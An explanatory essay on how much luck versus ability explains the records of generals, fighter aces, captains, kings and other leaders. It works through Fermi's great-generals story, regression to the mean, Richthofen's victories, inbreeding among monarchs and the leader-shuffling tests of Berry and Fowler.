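### Fermi and the great generals

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Fermi asked Groves how many generals were great, and Groves said about three in every hundred. When Fermi asked what made a general great, Groves said winning five major battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that if the two sides are usually about equal, a general has a 1/2 chance of winning one battle, 1/4 of winning two in a row, and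 1/32, or about 3%, of winning five. Luck alone could therefore produce as many great generals as Groves had counted.

The conversation may never have happened. Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* quotes the story from *Out of the Crisis*, a 1980s book by the management expert W. Edwards Deming, and gives John Keegan's *The Face of Battle* (1976) as Deming's source. Keegan's book appeared more than thirty years after the supposed conversation. *Probabilità e Paradosso (Probability and Paradox)* (2007) cites Deming but calls the general Robert Groves. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, the astronomer Carl Sagan leaves Groves out and has Fermi talk to a group of American officers. A message-board thread, *"Great generals" and mathematics*, reports that Sagan once said he had heard the story at the University of Chicago, where Fermi had taught, and that the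 main biographical books on Fermi and Groves don't mention it. Three per cent is so close to 1/32 that someone may have adjusted the numbers in the retelling.

If 1,000 equally able generals each fight five battles, with a 50% chance of winning each, about 31 will win all five. A historian who finds 31 such generals among 1,000 therefore has no reason yet to think that any of them was special.

But the calculation also assumes that every general fights exactly five battles. Many generals never command in a major battle. If only one in five of them fought five battles, luck would give about 0.6% of all generals a perfect record, and Groves's 3%, which was presumably a guess, would be nearly five times that. On the other hand, a general who fights ten battles at even odds has an 11% chance of winning five in a row at some point.

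### Five wins in a row, and ten

Fermi's calculation doesn't show that generals have no ability, because a world with some gifted generals would look much the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 generals, 100 are gifted and win 70% of their battles, while the other 900 are ordinary and win 50%. The table gives the number expected to be unbeaten after one, five and ten battles.

| Battles won in a row | Gifted generals | Ordinary generals | Chance that an unbeaten general is gifted |
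|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 450 | 13% |
| 5 | 17 | 28 | 37% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 76% |

After five battles, about 45 of 1,000 generals (4.5%) are unbeaten, compared with 31 (3.1%) if nobody had any special ability. The figure "about three out of every hundred" is too rough to distinguish these two rates. A historian would need accurate records of more than 600 generals to distinguish them with much confidence.

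In this example, five straight wins are evidence of ability, since they raise the chance that a general is gifted from 10% to 37%, but most generals with five wins are still ordinary. Ten straight wins are much stronger evidence, because each further win multiplies the odds by another 1.4. Fermi is therefore right to ask, at the end of Sagan's version of the story, whether any general has won ten in a row.

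Defenders of great commanders often mean someone much rarer and better than a general who wins 70% of the time. The military historian Victor Davis Hanson argues that the lives of millions often depend on "just a few rare commanders of genius". Suppose that one general in 1,000 is a genius who wins 95% of even battles, and the other 999 win half. We should then expect 32 generals to win five in a row, instead of the 31 expected by chance alone, so Fermi's calculation is no evidence against Hanson's view. A general who won five in a row would have only a 2% chance of being the genius. That chance rises to 38% after ten straight wins and 94% after fifteen.

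The gap in skill between generals could also be smaller than in the first example. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a model that the organisation theorist James March developed in 1977 to explain the careers of senior executives. Each round of promotion removes the least skilled candidates, so those who reach the top are all very good and differ little in skill. March found support for this in the records of school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose chances of promotion or dismissal hardly seemed to depend on who they were. Generals also get their commands through repeated promotion. If the gifted ones win only 55% of their battles, ten straight wins raise the chance that a general is gifted from 10% to just 22%. In March's model, an unbeaten general may be highly skilled and still have a better record than the others because of luck.

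### Why great records rarely continue

Of the 45 generals who won five battles in a row, 17 were gifted and 28 were ordinary. If they all fight a sixth evenly matched battle, we should expect about 26 of them, or 57%, to win. Since they all won their first five, they will seem to have declined sharply, though none of them has become any worse.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt, so the next result tends to be closer to average. Past wins don't make a defeat more likely. The 45 generals still do slightly better than generals as a whole, who win 52% of the time.

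About 19 of the 45 will lose their sixth battle, and historians will probably look for a reason. They may decide that the general had grown old or overconfident, or that he had a cold, as French historians said of Napoleon at Borodino. Sometimes they will be right, but we should expect many such defeats even if nothing has changed.

The reverse happens to generals who lose. About 28 of the 1,000 will lose their first five battles, nearly all of them ordinary generals, and about half will win the sixth. If the minister of war reprimands them after the fifth defeat, he will see a great improvement and may conclude that reprimands work. Kahneman met Israeli flight instructors who had drawn this conclusion because cadets usually flew better after a reprimand for a bad manoeuvre and worse after praise for a good one.

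### Richthofen's eighty victories

A fighter pilot with at least five victories is called an ace. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had 80 in the First World War. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that luck could have produced his score, because the odds in German pilots' fights were strongly in their favor. If the odds had been even, the chance of winning 80 fights in a row would have been about one in a trillion trillion.

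Simkin and Roychowdhury used lists of all 2,894 German fighter pilots, who were credited with 6,759 victories. They counted 810 defeats, in which the pilot died or was captured, or more than eight victories for each defeat. The Germans may have been better pilots, but they also often fought less well armed aircraft, mostly over their own side of the lines, where a German who had to land was safe and an Allied pilot was not. They also sometimes claimed three victories when the Allies had lost only one or two planes. None of this matters much to the argument, because it compares German pilots only with one another.

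A *recorded engagement* here means a fight that ended in a credited victory or a defeat. The defeat rate was 810 ÷ (6,759 + 810), or 10.7%. If every pilot had this same rate, his chance of winning 80 recorded engagements in a row would be 0.893 to the 80th power, or about 1 in 8,500. With 2,894 pilots trying, the chance that at least one would succeed is 29%.

This figure is probably much too high, because it assumes that every pilot went on fighting until he lost. On that assumption, about 1,640 of the Germans should have become aces and about 310 should have finished without a victory. The actual numbers were 392 and 1,567. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that many pilots joined late in the war or did not look for a fight. With far fewer men fighting long enough to have a chance at 80 victories, a score like Richthofen's would have been less likely.

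The 29% also depends on what counts as a defeat. It excludes 431 cases in which a pilot was wounded but survived, because the German rules for victories required the enemy to be dead or captured. If all of these count, the defeat rate rises to 15.5%, and the chance that anyone wins 80 in a row falls to about 0.4%. But counting them all overstates defeats, since some wounded pilots returned to the front. Richthofen was shot in the head in July 1917 and was flying again within weeks.

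Simkin and Roychowdhury's second analysis is better because it lets pilots differ in skill. They found that pilots lost 24.7% of their first recorded engagements and 7.1% of their fifth, and that the loss rate settled at around 3% after about ten. This could happen even if no pilot improved, because the weaker ones would die early and the remaining pilots would be more skilled on average.

So they assumed that each pilot had a fixed defeat rate, and looked for the mixture of rates that best explained how many pilots had each score and how many of those had lost their next fight. Among mixtures that fitted the data about equally well, they preferred the more spread-out ones. They then used Bayes' theorem to estimate each man's rate from his own record and the mixture. Richthofen lost one recorded engagement in 81, or 1.2%, but their best estimate of his underlying rate was 2.5%. This is another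 example of regression to the mean, since the mixture contains few pilots with a rate as low as 1.2%, and his record therefore probably included some luck. About 27% of pilots had a rate of 2.5% or lower, which would put Richthofen only in the top 27% for skill.

Their figures for the other leading aces support adjusting Richthofen's defeat rate upwards. The 34 pilots with at least 30 victories fought 315 recorded engagements after their thirtieth and lost 11 of them, or 3.5%. But 11 defeats are very little evidence about the best few pilots. Richthofen's record is slightly more likely at a true defeat rate of 1% than at 2.5%, so his place in the top 27% depends heavily on how many pilots with a 1% rate the mixture contains.

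The analysis also ignores learning. Pilots may have lost less often after ten fights because they had improved, and Simkin and Roychowdhury say that nobody can separate this from the early deaths of weaker pilots. They argue that allowing for learning would make the estimated differences in pilots' inborn ability even smaller, and so make Richthofen look less unusual. That is reasonable if the question is whether he was born with a gift, but he was still an exceptional pilot if he had learned to fight better than almost anyone else.

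A more serious problem is that pilots did not have equal opportunities. A pilot with a 2.5% defeat rate has about a 13% chance of winning 80 recorded engagements in a row. If 27% of the Germans, or about 780 men, were at least this good and had all kept fighting until they lost, at least 100 of them should have reached 80 victories. Only Richthofen did, and the next highest score was 62. He therefore differed from these men mostly in how many engagements he fought.

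Richthofen's score was partly luck, such as when he joined and where his superiors sent him. He also led a squadron and later a wing, which gave him more say over when to attack. Rank sometimes helped a pilot to win a disputed claim, though Simkin and Roychowdhury found no evidence that this was common. But finding enemy aircraft, catching them and wanting to fight them are also abilities, and their analysis doesn't measure them. The analysis gives good reason to think that many other pilots were about as likely as Richthofen to survive a given fight, but it doesn't justify the stronger claim that the top aces got their scores mostly by luck.

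Simkin and Roychowdhury found in an earlier paper that aces' fame, which they measured by the number of Google results, grew exponentially with their victories. If so, even moderate luck could make one pilot many times more famous than another who was just as good.

### When the best record belongs to a less able person

In the cases so far, a longer run of victories has always meant at least a slightly higher chance of ability. But in 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described conditions under which the people with the very best results are less able, on average, than those just below them. Liu and Tsay explain that this can happen when people differ little in ability but greatly in how much an early success helps them later.

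In an invented example, two armies split the 1,000 generals equally, so each has 50 gifted and 450 ordinary ones. In the steady army, earlier results don't affect later battles, and gifted generals win 70% of the time and ordinary ones 50%, as before. In the snowball army, a general who wins his first battle gets the best troops and is certain to win the next four. One who loses gets the worst troops and loses all four. These are the combined results for both armies after five battles.

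| Battles won out of five | Gifted generals | Ordinary generals | Share who are gifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 239 | 15% |
| 4 | 18 | 70 | 20% |
| 3 | 15 | 141 | 10% |

The generals with four wins are more likely to be gifted than those with five. Nearly all the perfect records come from the snowball army, where one lucky win was enough. Nobody in the snowball army can finish with exactly four wins, so a general with four must have won them separately. A minister who knew which army each general served in would not be misled, because within the steady army 37% of generals with five wins are gifted, compared with only 20% of those with four.

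Liu and Tsay give a real example from pop music. Among 8,297 acts on the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008, those with a top-20 hit reached only about number 40 to 45, on average, with their next single. The acts that did best next time had peaked between 22 and 30. A song that is already popular attracts more listeners, so a big hit may owe more to this effect than to the musicians. Liu and Tsay also cite a finding that the very highest earners score lower on cognitive tests than people who earn a little less. In their own study of academic papers, the dip came among moderately highly cited papers rather than at the top.

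Early victories can help generals too. A winner may get more troops, better officers and new allies, and his enemies may fear him. But other countries may also unite against him and learn his methods, as happened to Napoleon. Denrell and Liu's result depends on early success greatly improving the chances of later success, and none of the evidence that Liu and Tsay describe comes from battles. The result is a reason to examine what each victory added to a general's next army, not to assume that the most successful generals were mediocre.

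Liu and Tsay describe another of March's models, from 1991, that may suit generals better. When many firms compete, the winner is likely to be one whose results vary widely, even if its average result is poor. If a hundred generals compete to conquer the most territory, the winner will probably be one who took enormous risks, and other generals who took the same risks will be among the worst failures.

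### How battles differ from coin tosses

Most battles have one winner and one loser, so commanders as a group win about half of them, but that doesn't make each battle an even contest. Alexander the Great, for example, invaded Persia with the army he inherited from his father. Suppose that 1,000 generals are equally able, but half inherit strong armies and win 80% of their battles, while the other half inherit weak ones and win 20%. About 164 of them will win five in a row, more than five times Fermi's figure. Finding far more great records than coin tosses would produce therefore doesn't show that some generals were more able than others.

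Generals can also refuse battle. Bevin Alexander, in *How Great Generals Win*, writes that great generals don't send troops straight into a battle the enemy is ready for. Suppose two generals fight equally well, and each has an 80% chance of victory in half the battles open to him and a 20% chance in the other half. The general who accepts every battle has a 3% chance of winning his first five, while the one who fights only when the odds favour him has a 33% chance.

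The second general deserves credit for this if he judged the odds himself, even though he is no better once the fighting starts. But his record leaves out what he lost by refusing battle. Barclay gave up whole provinces in 1812 to avoid fighting Napoleon, and a list of battles won and lost would not show whether that was wise. The enemy can refuse battle too. If weaker armies usually get away, the armies that fight will be more evenly matched than armies in general, and Fermi's assumption of equal odds becomes more reasonable.

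Generals also differ from coins in that they may lose their commands after a defeat. If rulers dismissed each of the 1,000 generals in the first example after his first defeat, only the 45 with perfect records would remain after five battles, and all of them would look brilliant. The rulers would have dismissed 83 of the 100 gifted generals, who would have no chance to show that they had been unlucky. Chance also affects who gets a command in the first place. An article from the History News Network argues that it often matters as much as skill in determining who is in charge at a given time and place.

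Napoleon is a useful exception because, once he ruled France, nobody could dismiss him for losing a battle, so his record is long and includes defeats. By common counts he fought about 60 battles and won the great majority. If he won 50, and all 60 were even fights, the chance of winning at least that many by luck would be about one in 12 million. Luck in even fights therefore can't plausibly explain such a record, however many generals there have been. But an ordinary general whose army gave him an 80% chance in every battle would have about one chance in three of doing as well. To find out how much Napoleon's army contributed, historians have to compare him with other generals who fought with similar forces, as researchers try to do with regressions on battle data.

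## Measurements of how much leaders and commanders matter

A *regression* estimates how an outcome varies with several other things at once. A researcher who has the results of a few hundred battles, the sizes of the armies and facts about the generals can use one to estimate how much more often experienced generals won than inexperienced ones with similar armies. Other researchers have used related methods to study army captains, kings and sports coaches.

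Regression doesn't remove hindsight bias from the data. If an expert rated each general's skill already knowing who had won, a regression using those ratings may link skill to victory even if generals make no difference. The source of each measure of a leader therefore matters.

### Generals and their battles

The Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle wrote in 1841 that the history of the world is "but the biography of great men", which is close to the view Tolstoy attacked. In 1979 Simonton, the psychologist who studied the fame of monarchs, tested both men's ideas on the military careers of Napoleon and his contemporaries. Each idea accounted for a statistically significant share of the differences in military success, more than chance would easily produce, and Simonton gave the score in his paper's title as "Carlyle 1, Tolstoy 1".

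This draw is between two extreme views, Tolstoy's denial that commanders had any influence and the claim that great men made history alone. Both views are wrong if commanders and circumstances each explain something, so the draw doesn't mean that the two mattered equally. Napoleon's effect is also hard to separate from that of his army, since few of his contemporaries commanded anything like it.

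In 1980 Simonton published a broader study of land battles. Using four facts, he could identify the winner in 71% of 326 battles, compared with about 50% by guessing. Three of the facts concerned the general: his years of experience, his winning streak and his willingness to take the offensive. The fourth was whether an army had a divided command. In 205 battles, the general's total of earlier victories, the size of the army, divided command and the date together explained 18% of the variance in the two sides' relative casualties. Simonton concluded that individual factors mattered more for victory and situational ones for casualties.

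Hindsight can hardly distort these measures, because a winning streak is a count of past battles. But a streak depends on more than the general. An ordinary general with a strong army can win several battles in a row and will probably win the next one too. Willingness to attack has a similar problem, since generals prefer to attack when they expect to win. So the 71% shows that facts about generals help predict victory, but not how much the generals contributed to it.

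Expert ratings are riskier to use than counts. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, lists a 1983 compilation for the US Army that covers 600 land battles between 1600 and 1973 and includes "judgmental assessment" of factors related to the outcomes. The experts knew who had won, so using their ratings to explain victories may be circular.

Economists have nevertheless tried to estimate how different factors combine to produce victory. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) treated success in battles of the same period as the output of a "military production function", as one might treat cars as the output of labour and machines. Their inputs included non-material factors as well as the strength of the forces. The quality of an army's leadership is harder to verify than its size, because historians have no equivalent of muster rolls to check it against.

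Another analysis of historical battles found that an advantage in leadership mattered for hundreds of years, while tanks, air sorties and intelligence were more important in the twentieth century. Machines may have reduced the influence of generals. Experts may also have credited leadership with whatever they could not otherwise explain, and done so less when they had tank numbers to explain the outcome.

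Political scientists have also studied more than 250 battles of the American Civil War, using biographies of hundreds of commanders. Union armies did better under competent commanders, while Confederate armies did better under loyal ones. This difference is odd, though the two armies may have differed in how much their commanders varied in each trait. Whether hindsight affects such a result depends on which parts of a biography the researcher uses. A commander's class rank at West Point, the American military academy, dates from before the war, but a biographer's remark that he was able or devoted may depend on how his battles went.

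### Ranking generals by wins

In 2017 the data analyst Ethan Arsht tried to rank generals using *wins above replacement*, a baseball statistic that estimates how many more games a team wins with a particular player than it would with a readily available substitute. InsideHook's *The Greatest Tactical General in History by the Numbers* (2017) reports that Arsht collected data on battles from Wikipedia, accounted for the number and type of troops on each side, and rated thousands of generals. Napoleon came first by a wide margin, followed by Julius Caesar.

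Adding up a score for each battle favours generals who fought often. Suppose an average general would have had a 50% chance of winning each battle, so that a win adds half a point to a general's score and a loss subtracts half a point. In Arsht's data, Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles and Alexander the Great won all nine of his, so Napoleon would score 16.5 and Alexander 4.5.

| General | Wins | Losses | Total score | Score per battle |
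|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon | 38 | 5 | 16.5 | 0.38 |
| Alexander the Great | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| An invented general who wins 60% of the time | 36 | 24 | 6.0 | 0.10 |

The invented general finishes ahead of Alexander only because he fought 60 battles. Ranking generals by their score per battle would also be unfair, because anyone who won his only battle would tie with Alexander. A better method would start every general at the average and move him further from it as evidence accumulated. Napoleon might still come first, since his 43 battles are much better evidence than Alexander's nine.

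Arsht's choice of battles also affected the ranking. According to InsideHook, another Wikipedia page listed more than 20 of Alexander's battles, including sieges and similar fights, and Genghis Khan was missing from the ranking. Wikipedia's editors are more likely to write about battles people still remember, so hindsight affects which ones enter the data. The army sizes are also doubtful, especially for ancient battles, because chroniclers tended to exaggerate how many men their hero had defeated.

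Even with perfect data, the scores would not measure the commander effect. Arsht adjusted for troop numbers but not for terrain, and an army's training, supplies and junior officers could also raise its general's score. He compared each general with an average general who had the same number of troops, but Napoleon's realistic substitute was one of his marshals, who might have won many of the same battles with the same army.

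Arsht's ranking did not always match the generals' reputations. Robert E. Lee, the famous Confederate commander, came out as possibly below average. Arsht described the project as a way to practise coding, not as serious scholarship.

### Winning battles and losing wars

The military historian Cathal Nolan thinks that even a perfect ranking of this kind would miss what matters. In *Do Generals Matter?* (2019), he accepts that a superior general may win a battle or a campaign, but argues that generals matter far less in long wars between great powers than most military histories suggest. Hannibal won at Cannae, Napoleon at Austerlitz, and Hitler's armies in many battles between 1939 and 1941, but all lost their wars. Their opponents survived early defeats, mobilised their resources, found allies and wore them down.

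Nolan also explains why historians might have missed this. Great battles are exciting and have heroes, while attrition is slow, ugly and hard to credit to anyone. Historians therefore write about the few bold generals and neglect the many who held a defensive line on their governments' orders.

Nolan's evidence consists of historical cases. He writes that defensive strategies have won "far more often" than operational brilliance, but he doesn't count the wars that fit his claim or the wars that fit the opposite one, such as Prussia's seven-week victory over Austria in 1866. He also calls Germany's defeat in 1945 a "foreseeable catastrophe", but it was much harder to foresee in July 1940, after France had surrendered and before the Soviet Union or the United States had entered the war.

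Austerlitz is a weaker example for Nolan than it looks. Austria made peace within a month of the battle, so Napoleon won that part of the war quickly. He lost to a different coalition more than eight years later. Nolan could reply that Austria was fighting again by 1809, but very few victories would count if they had to stop the enemy from ever returning to war.

Defenders of commanders can also point out that a general can have a large effect and still lose. If a country has a 5% chance of winning under an ordinary general and 20% under a brilliant one, the brilliant general matters a great deal, even though he will probably lose. Attrition is also a strategy that someone has to choose. In 1812, Barclay de Tolly kept retreating while other Russian generals demanded a battle. Nolan himself writes of "wiser leaders" who told their armies to stay on the defensive, so part of his argument is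 about which leaders deserve credit rather than whether any do.

The importance of commanders may be easiest to show with bad ones. The Dupuy Institute reviews King's study of the British Highland Division in Normandy in 1944. King thought the division struggled for several reasons, but he considered the shortcomings of its commander, Major General Charles Bullen-Smith, "the critical factor". The army replaced Bullen-Smith that July, and by most accounts the division fought better afterwards. Regression to the mean would probably have brought some improvement without a new commander. King also knew how the division had performed when he judged Bullen-Smith. Nolan could accept King's account, since the Allies won in Normandy even with a struggling division.

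### Captains who kept their men

Armies that fight wars of attrition have to keep their soldiers from deserting. In the American Civil War, about 220,000 of the 2.2 million men in the Union Army deserted, and the army executed only 147 of them. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) studies how much captains influenced desertion. A captain led a company of about 100 men, mostly volunteers who had often elected him.

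The economists used the army's rosters to work out how many men deserted from each company in each week of the war. This gave them almost 1.3 million weekly observations of 8,537 companies. They then estimated a score for each captain in the following way:

- They removed every week in which a company fought, about 8% of the total.
- For the remaining weeks, they estimated how many desertions to expect from the company's size and type, the calendar week, the colonel in charge of the regiment, and the soldiers' home counties and nationalities.
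- They gave a captain a high score if fewer men deserted under him than these facts predicted, and a low score if more did.

The scores left out the fighting, so battles could serve as a separate test. The scores predicted desertions during and just after battles, which they should not have done if they measured only luck in camp. In 19 of the largest battles, desertions rose by a total of 2.5% over the day of the battle and the next two days in companies whose captains scored above the median, and by 4.3% in companies with lower-scoring captains.

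The effect was also large for individual soldiers. On the main day of a major battle, the average soldier had a 3.9% chance of deserting. That chance was 1.6 percentage points lower if his captain's score was one *standard deviation* higher. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.

Ferrara and colleagues tested whether good captains had simply been given loyal companies. They found no relation between desertions under a captain's predecessor and the new captain's score. They also looked at companies whose captain had died in the previous battle. The army could not choose when this happened, and the next captain might be better or worse. When the replacement was better, desertions in the company's next battle fell by about 7%.

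High-scoring captains do not seem to have retained their men by keeping them out of danger. The researchers digitised 125 battle maps and measured how far each unit stood from the enemy. Companies with high-scoring captains stood no further away. These captains and their men were also more likely to die in battle, which suggests that the captains led from the front.

Differences between captains accounted for more of the variation in desertions than differences between colonels or generals did. This is a reasonable finding about desertion, but it doesn't show that captains mattered more than generals for winning. A captain saw his soldiers every day, while a general mainly decided where thousands of them should fight. A good captain may hold his company together and still lose it in an attack that the general should never have ordered.

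The scores depend on recorded desertions, not on anyone's opinion of the captain, so hindsight is unlikely to affect them and they can be used to test opinions. High-scoring captains were more likely to appear as heroes, leaders or brave men in postwar biographies, so their reputations had some basis. For colonels, who ranked higher, the researchers found no similar relation between biographers' praise and how well the colonels had kept their men from deserting. High-scoring captains were also no more likely to be promoted, so the Union Army did not reliably recognise its better ones.

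The captains' ages, wealth, literacy and occupations in the 1860 census did not predict their scores, so the better captains would have been hard to pick in advance. Experience helped, mostly in the first few months, but its effect was small compared with the differences between captains.

### Kings and their cousins

Captains' deaths are useful to researchers because they change the leader for reasons unrelated to his performance. Hereditary monarchy is useful for a similar reason, since kings usually inherited the throne regardless of their ability.

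In 1913 Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist, published ratings of European monarchs and of how their states had fared, grading each as good, bad or in between. He rated the rulers' intellect from reference books and histories, and the states on such things as finances, commerce, law and order, territory and prestige. Ottinger and Voigtländer, in *History's Masters*, used his ratings of 339 reigns in 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. The correlation between a ruler's ability and the state's performance was high, at about 0.6.

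This correlation alone is weak evidence that kings affected how their countries fared. Woods rated both the king and the kingdom, and the historians he relied on knew how each reign had ended. If they called kings wise because their countries prospered, the two ratings would correlate even if kings had no effect. Prosperous countries might also have produced better kings by educating their princes better.

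Ottinger and Voigtländer tried to solve this problem with an *instrumental variable*, which is something that changes the suspected cause and is connected with the outcome only through that cause. A lottery would be ideal. If a lottery made some kings abler than others, and the abler kings' states then did better, the difference could not be due to historians' prejudices about which countries deserved able kings or to the princes' schooling.

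They used inbreeding as a substitute for a lottery. European royal families often married relatives, not knowing that this raises the risk of genetic disorders and can reduce children's intelligence. The *coefficient of inbreeding* is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because they came from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of a brother and sister.

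Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36%. About half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest from generations of earlier marriages between relatives. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain did badly under him. Carlos III, who took the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%. Woods considered him enlightened and efficient, and Spain did well under him. Two kings are too few to prove anything, but the economists could compare 238 rulers in this way, always with other rulers of the same state.

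The calculation for territory has three steps. First, when a ruler's inbreeding was one standard deviation higher, his state's territory grew by about 4.7 percentage points less during his reign. Second, the same increase in inbreeding lowered his rated ability by 0.292 standard deviations. Third, if inbreeding affected territory only by lowering ability, dividing the first number by the second gives the effect of ability:

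0.047 ÷ 0.292 ≈ 0.16

An increase of one standard deviation in ability raised territorial growth by about 16%. A similar calculation gives about 14% for the urban population.

### Can Woods's opinions spoil the result?

Woods knew the results of every reign, so hindsight could easily have influenced his ratings. But he also believed that intermarriage among successful royal families produced superior rulers. That prejudice should have worked against the finding, because it gave him no reason to rate kings lower for being inbred.

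But using inbreeding as an instrument does not correct for every bias in Woods's ratings. Suppose a king was feeble because of inbreeding, but his ministers ran the country well. If Woods let his low opinion of the king affect his rating of the state, inbreeding would seem to harm the state through the king's lack of ability, even though it had lowered only Woods's rating of the state. Ottinger and Voigtländer also rated the rulers and states themselves and got similar values. Their ratings are a useful check on carelessness by Woods, but a weaker check on hindsight, because anyone rating a medieval king has to rely on historians who know what happened.

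Changes in a state's territory are better evidence than Woods's judgments of its rulers. Ottinger and Voigtländer measured each state's area from maps at five-year intervals and took the ruler's inbreeding from his family tree, so neither measure depends on Woods's opinion. More inbred rulers still had worse territorial results, which is good evidence that something about the ruler mattered.

The economists rely on Woods's ratings again when they turn this into an effect of *ability*, because they divide by the effect of inbreeding on those ratings. If he rated inbred kings lower partly because they had lost territory, that effect is too large and the final figure of 16% is too small, so the size of the result is less certain than its direction.

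Inbreeding might also be linked to territory in other ways. For example, a struggling dynasty might marry its own relatives because it had few allies, and then keep struggling in the next generation. The economists therefore separated the part of each inbreeding coefficient that came from the parents' obvious relationship, such as being cousins, from the part hidden further back in the family tree. A king's parents could choose whether to marry a cousin, but they could not calculate the hidden part. Using only the hidden part gave similar results. The state's earlier performance also did not predict the next ruler's ability.

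Inbreeding can weaken the body and the emotions as well as the intellect. In an exploratory analysis, about three quarters of its effect on the state's rated performance seemed to come from lower cognitive ability. Height, strength and lifespan did not explain the effect. The exact share is uncertain because all these qualities are hard to measure in people who died centuries ago.

The harm came mainly from the most inbred 30% of rulers, so the study is better evidence that an incapable king can damage a country than that a brilliant one can transform it.

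Able rulers expanded their states while taking part in fewer foreign wars, and they won a larger share of their battles. A count of victories would therefore miss part of what they contributed, because it would leave out the wars they sensibly avoided.

Simonton used a ruler's age, another fact that historians can't revise. In a 1984 study he divided the reigns of 25 long-serving absolute monarchs into 238 five-year periods. Older monarchs tended to do worse in foreign wars, and some measures of military and diplomatic success peaked when the monarch was about 42. He tried to control for differences between monarchs and for trends over time, but a king's ministers, generals and enemies grow older too.

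### Shuffling the leaders

Coefficients of inbreeding can't be used to study most leaders. In *Leadership or Luck?* (2021), the American political scientists Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler proposed a test that can be used more widely. Results under different leaders will always differ somewhat, even if the leaders have no effect, so the test checks whether the results differ more than they would if the same terms of office had come in another order.

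Suppose that a country's growth over nine years was 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3%. Its first leader served three years, the second four and the third two. The test then works like this:

1. Group the years by leader and calculate how much of the variation in growth the groups explain. Here growth never changed during anyone's term, so the leaders explain 100%.
2. Leave the growth figures where they are, but shuffle the order of the leaders, keeping the length of each term. The leader who served four years might now come first.
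3. Calculate how much of the variation these false terms explain.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the false terms do as well as the real ones.

With three leaders there are only six possible orders:

| Length of terms, in order | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 2 years (the real order) | 100% |
| 3, 2, 4 years | 85% |
| 4, 3, 2 years | 56% |
| 2, 3, 4 years | 47% |
| 2, 4, 3 years | 47% |
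| 4, 2, 3 years | 47% |

The false terms, which match no leader's actual time in office, explain at least 47% of the variation in growth. This happens because good years tend to cluster, as do bad ones, so almost any division of history into blocks will produce blocks that differ. A finding that leaders' real terms explain half the variation might therefore not be evidence that leaders affect growth.

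In this example the real order ranks first of the six. But if leaders made no difference, it would still rank first about one time in six. Berry and Fowler's method therefore combines many countries, companies or teams, which makes a lucky match much less likely.

They applied the test in politics, business and sport, and found that coaches affect their teams' results. Sport suits the method because teams play often under the same rules and every game has a clear result. Economic growth and company profits depend on many things that no leader controls, so the same test could easily miss a modest effect of a president or a chief executive.

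The test is less reliable when results determine how long leaders stay. If a club fires its coach after a bad season and then recovers by luck, the bad and good seasons will fall under different coaches. Shuffled terms will usually divide the seasons elsewhere, so the real coaches may seem to matter even if they don't. NBA coaches change their line-ups after narrow, uninformative losses, and club owners may fire coaches just as hastily.

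Shuffling would also be a good check on the comparison between captains and generals in the Union Army. The average company lasted about 150 weeks and had three or four captains, so each captain's score covers most of a year and could reflect an outbreak of disease or a hard winter in that company as well as anything the captain did. Captains who moved to another company would help to separate the captain's effect from the company's, but only about 2% did. The scores predict desertion in battle, which is evidence that they measure more than the company's circumstances, and comparing them with scores for false captains with shuffled terms would show how much more.

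### One leader's growth rate

Even when leaders matter as a group, it can be very hard to say which of them were good. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied countries whose leaders had died in office from natural causes or accidents since the Second World War. According to Ottinger and Voigtländer, Jones and Olken found that such a death changed annual growth in autocracies by about 2.1 percentage points. Some countries grew faster afterwards and others more slowly. Jones and Olken could therefore show that it mattered who led a country without knowing how good any one leader was.

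In *Leader Value Added* (2020), William Easterly and Steven Pennings tried to judge individual leaders using methods that economists use to estimate how much teachers improve their pupils' test scores. They concluded that a country's average economic growth under a leader is almost useless as a measure of what that leader contributed.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose leaders' real contributions to annual growth have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Luck, including harvests, oil prices and wars, also affects growth, with a standard deviation of five points each year, independently of the year before. Some of this luck cancels out over a five-year term, but its average still has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Luck then accounts for five sixths of the variation in average growth, and leaders for one sixth.

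If a country's economy grows three percentage points a year faster than expected under one leader, the best estimate is that she contributed half a point. Leaders still matter, because half a point a year adds up and the difference between a very good leader and a very bad one could be several points.

The same calculation applies to generals, but there are fewer observations. A president's record includes a growth figure for every year in office, whereas many generals fought only two or three major battles. Wins and losses also contain less information than growth rates, because a narrow victory counts the same as a crushing one.

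### Why the estimates differ

These researchers mostly agree that individual leaders can matter, but their figures are hard to compare. Ability varies much more among kings than among generals, who have all earned promotion, so a standard deviation represents a bigger difference in ability among kings. Kings could therefore look more important than generals even if ability mattered equally in both jobs.

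Leaders also differ in how much other people constrain them. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each monarch's power before his or her reign, using evidence such as whether parliament met and controlled taxes. They found that one standard deviation more ability increased territory by about 14% among rulers without substantial limits, but had no clear effect among the rest. In England, rulers' ability was correlated with the state's performance before 1600 but not afterwards, as parliament gained power. The estimate for constrained rulers is imprecise, but Ottinger and Voigtländer also cite research on companies in which chief executives mattered less when strong corporate governance restricted them.

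Differences in how much freedom commanders had may explain some of the disagreement about them. Napoleon as emperor could choose his wars, his marshals and his battlefields, so he had more ways to do good or harm than a general who took orders from a distant ministry. Nolan's defensive generals often had no permission to seek a decisive battle. If they made little difference, that would reflect their orders more than their ability.

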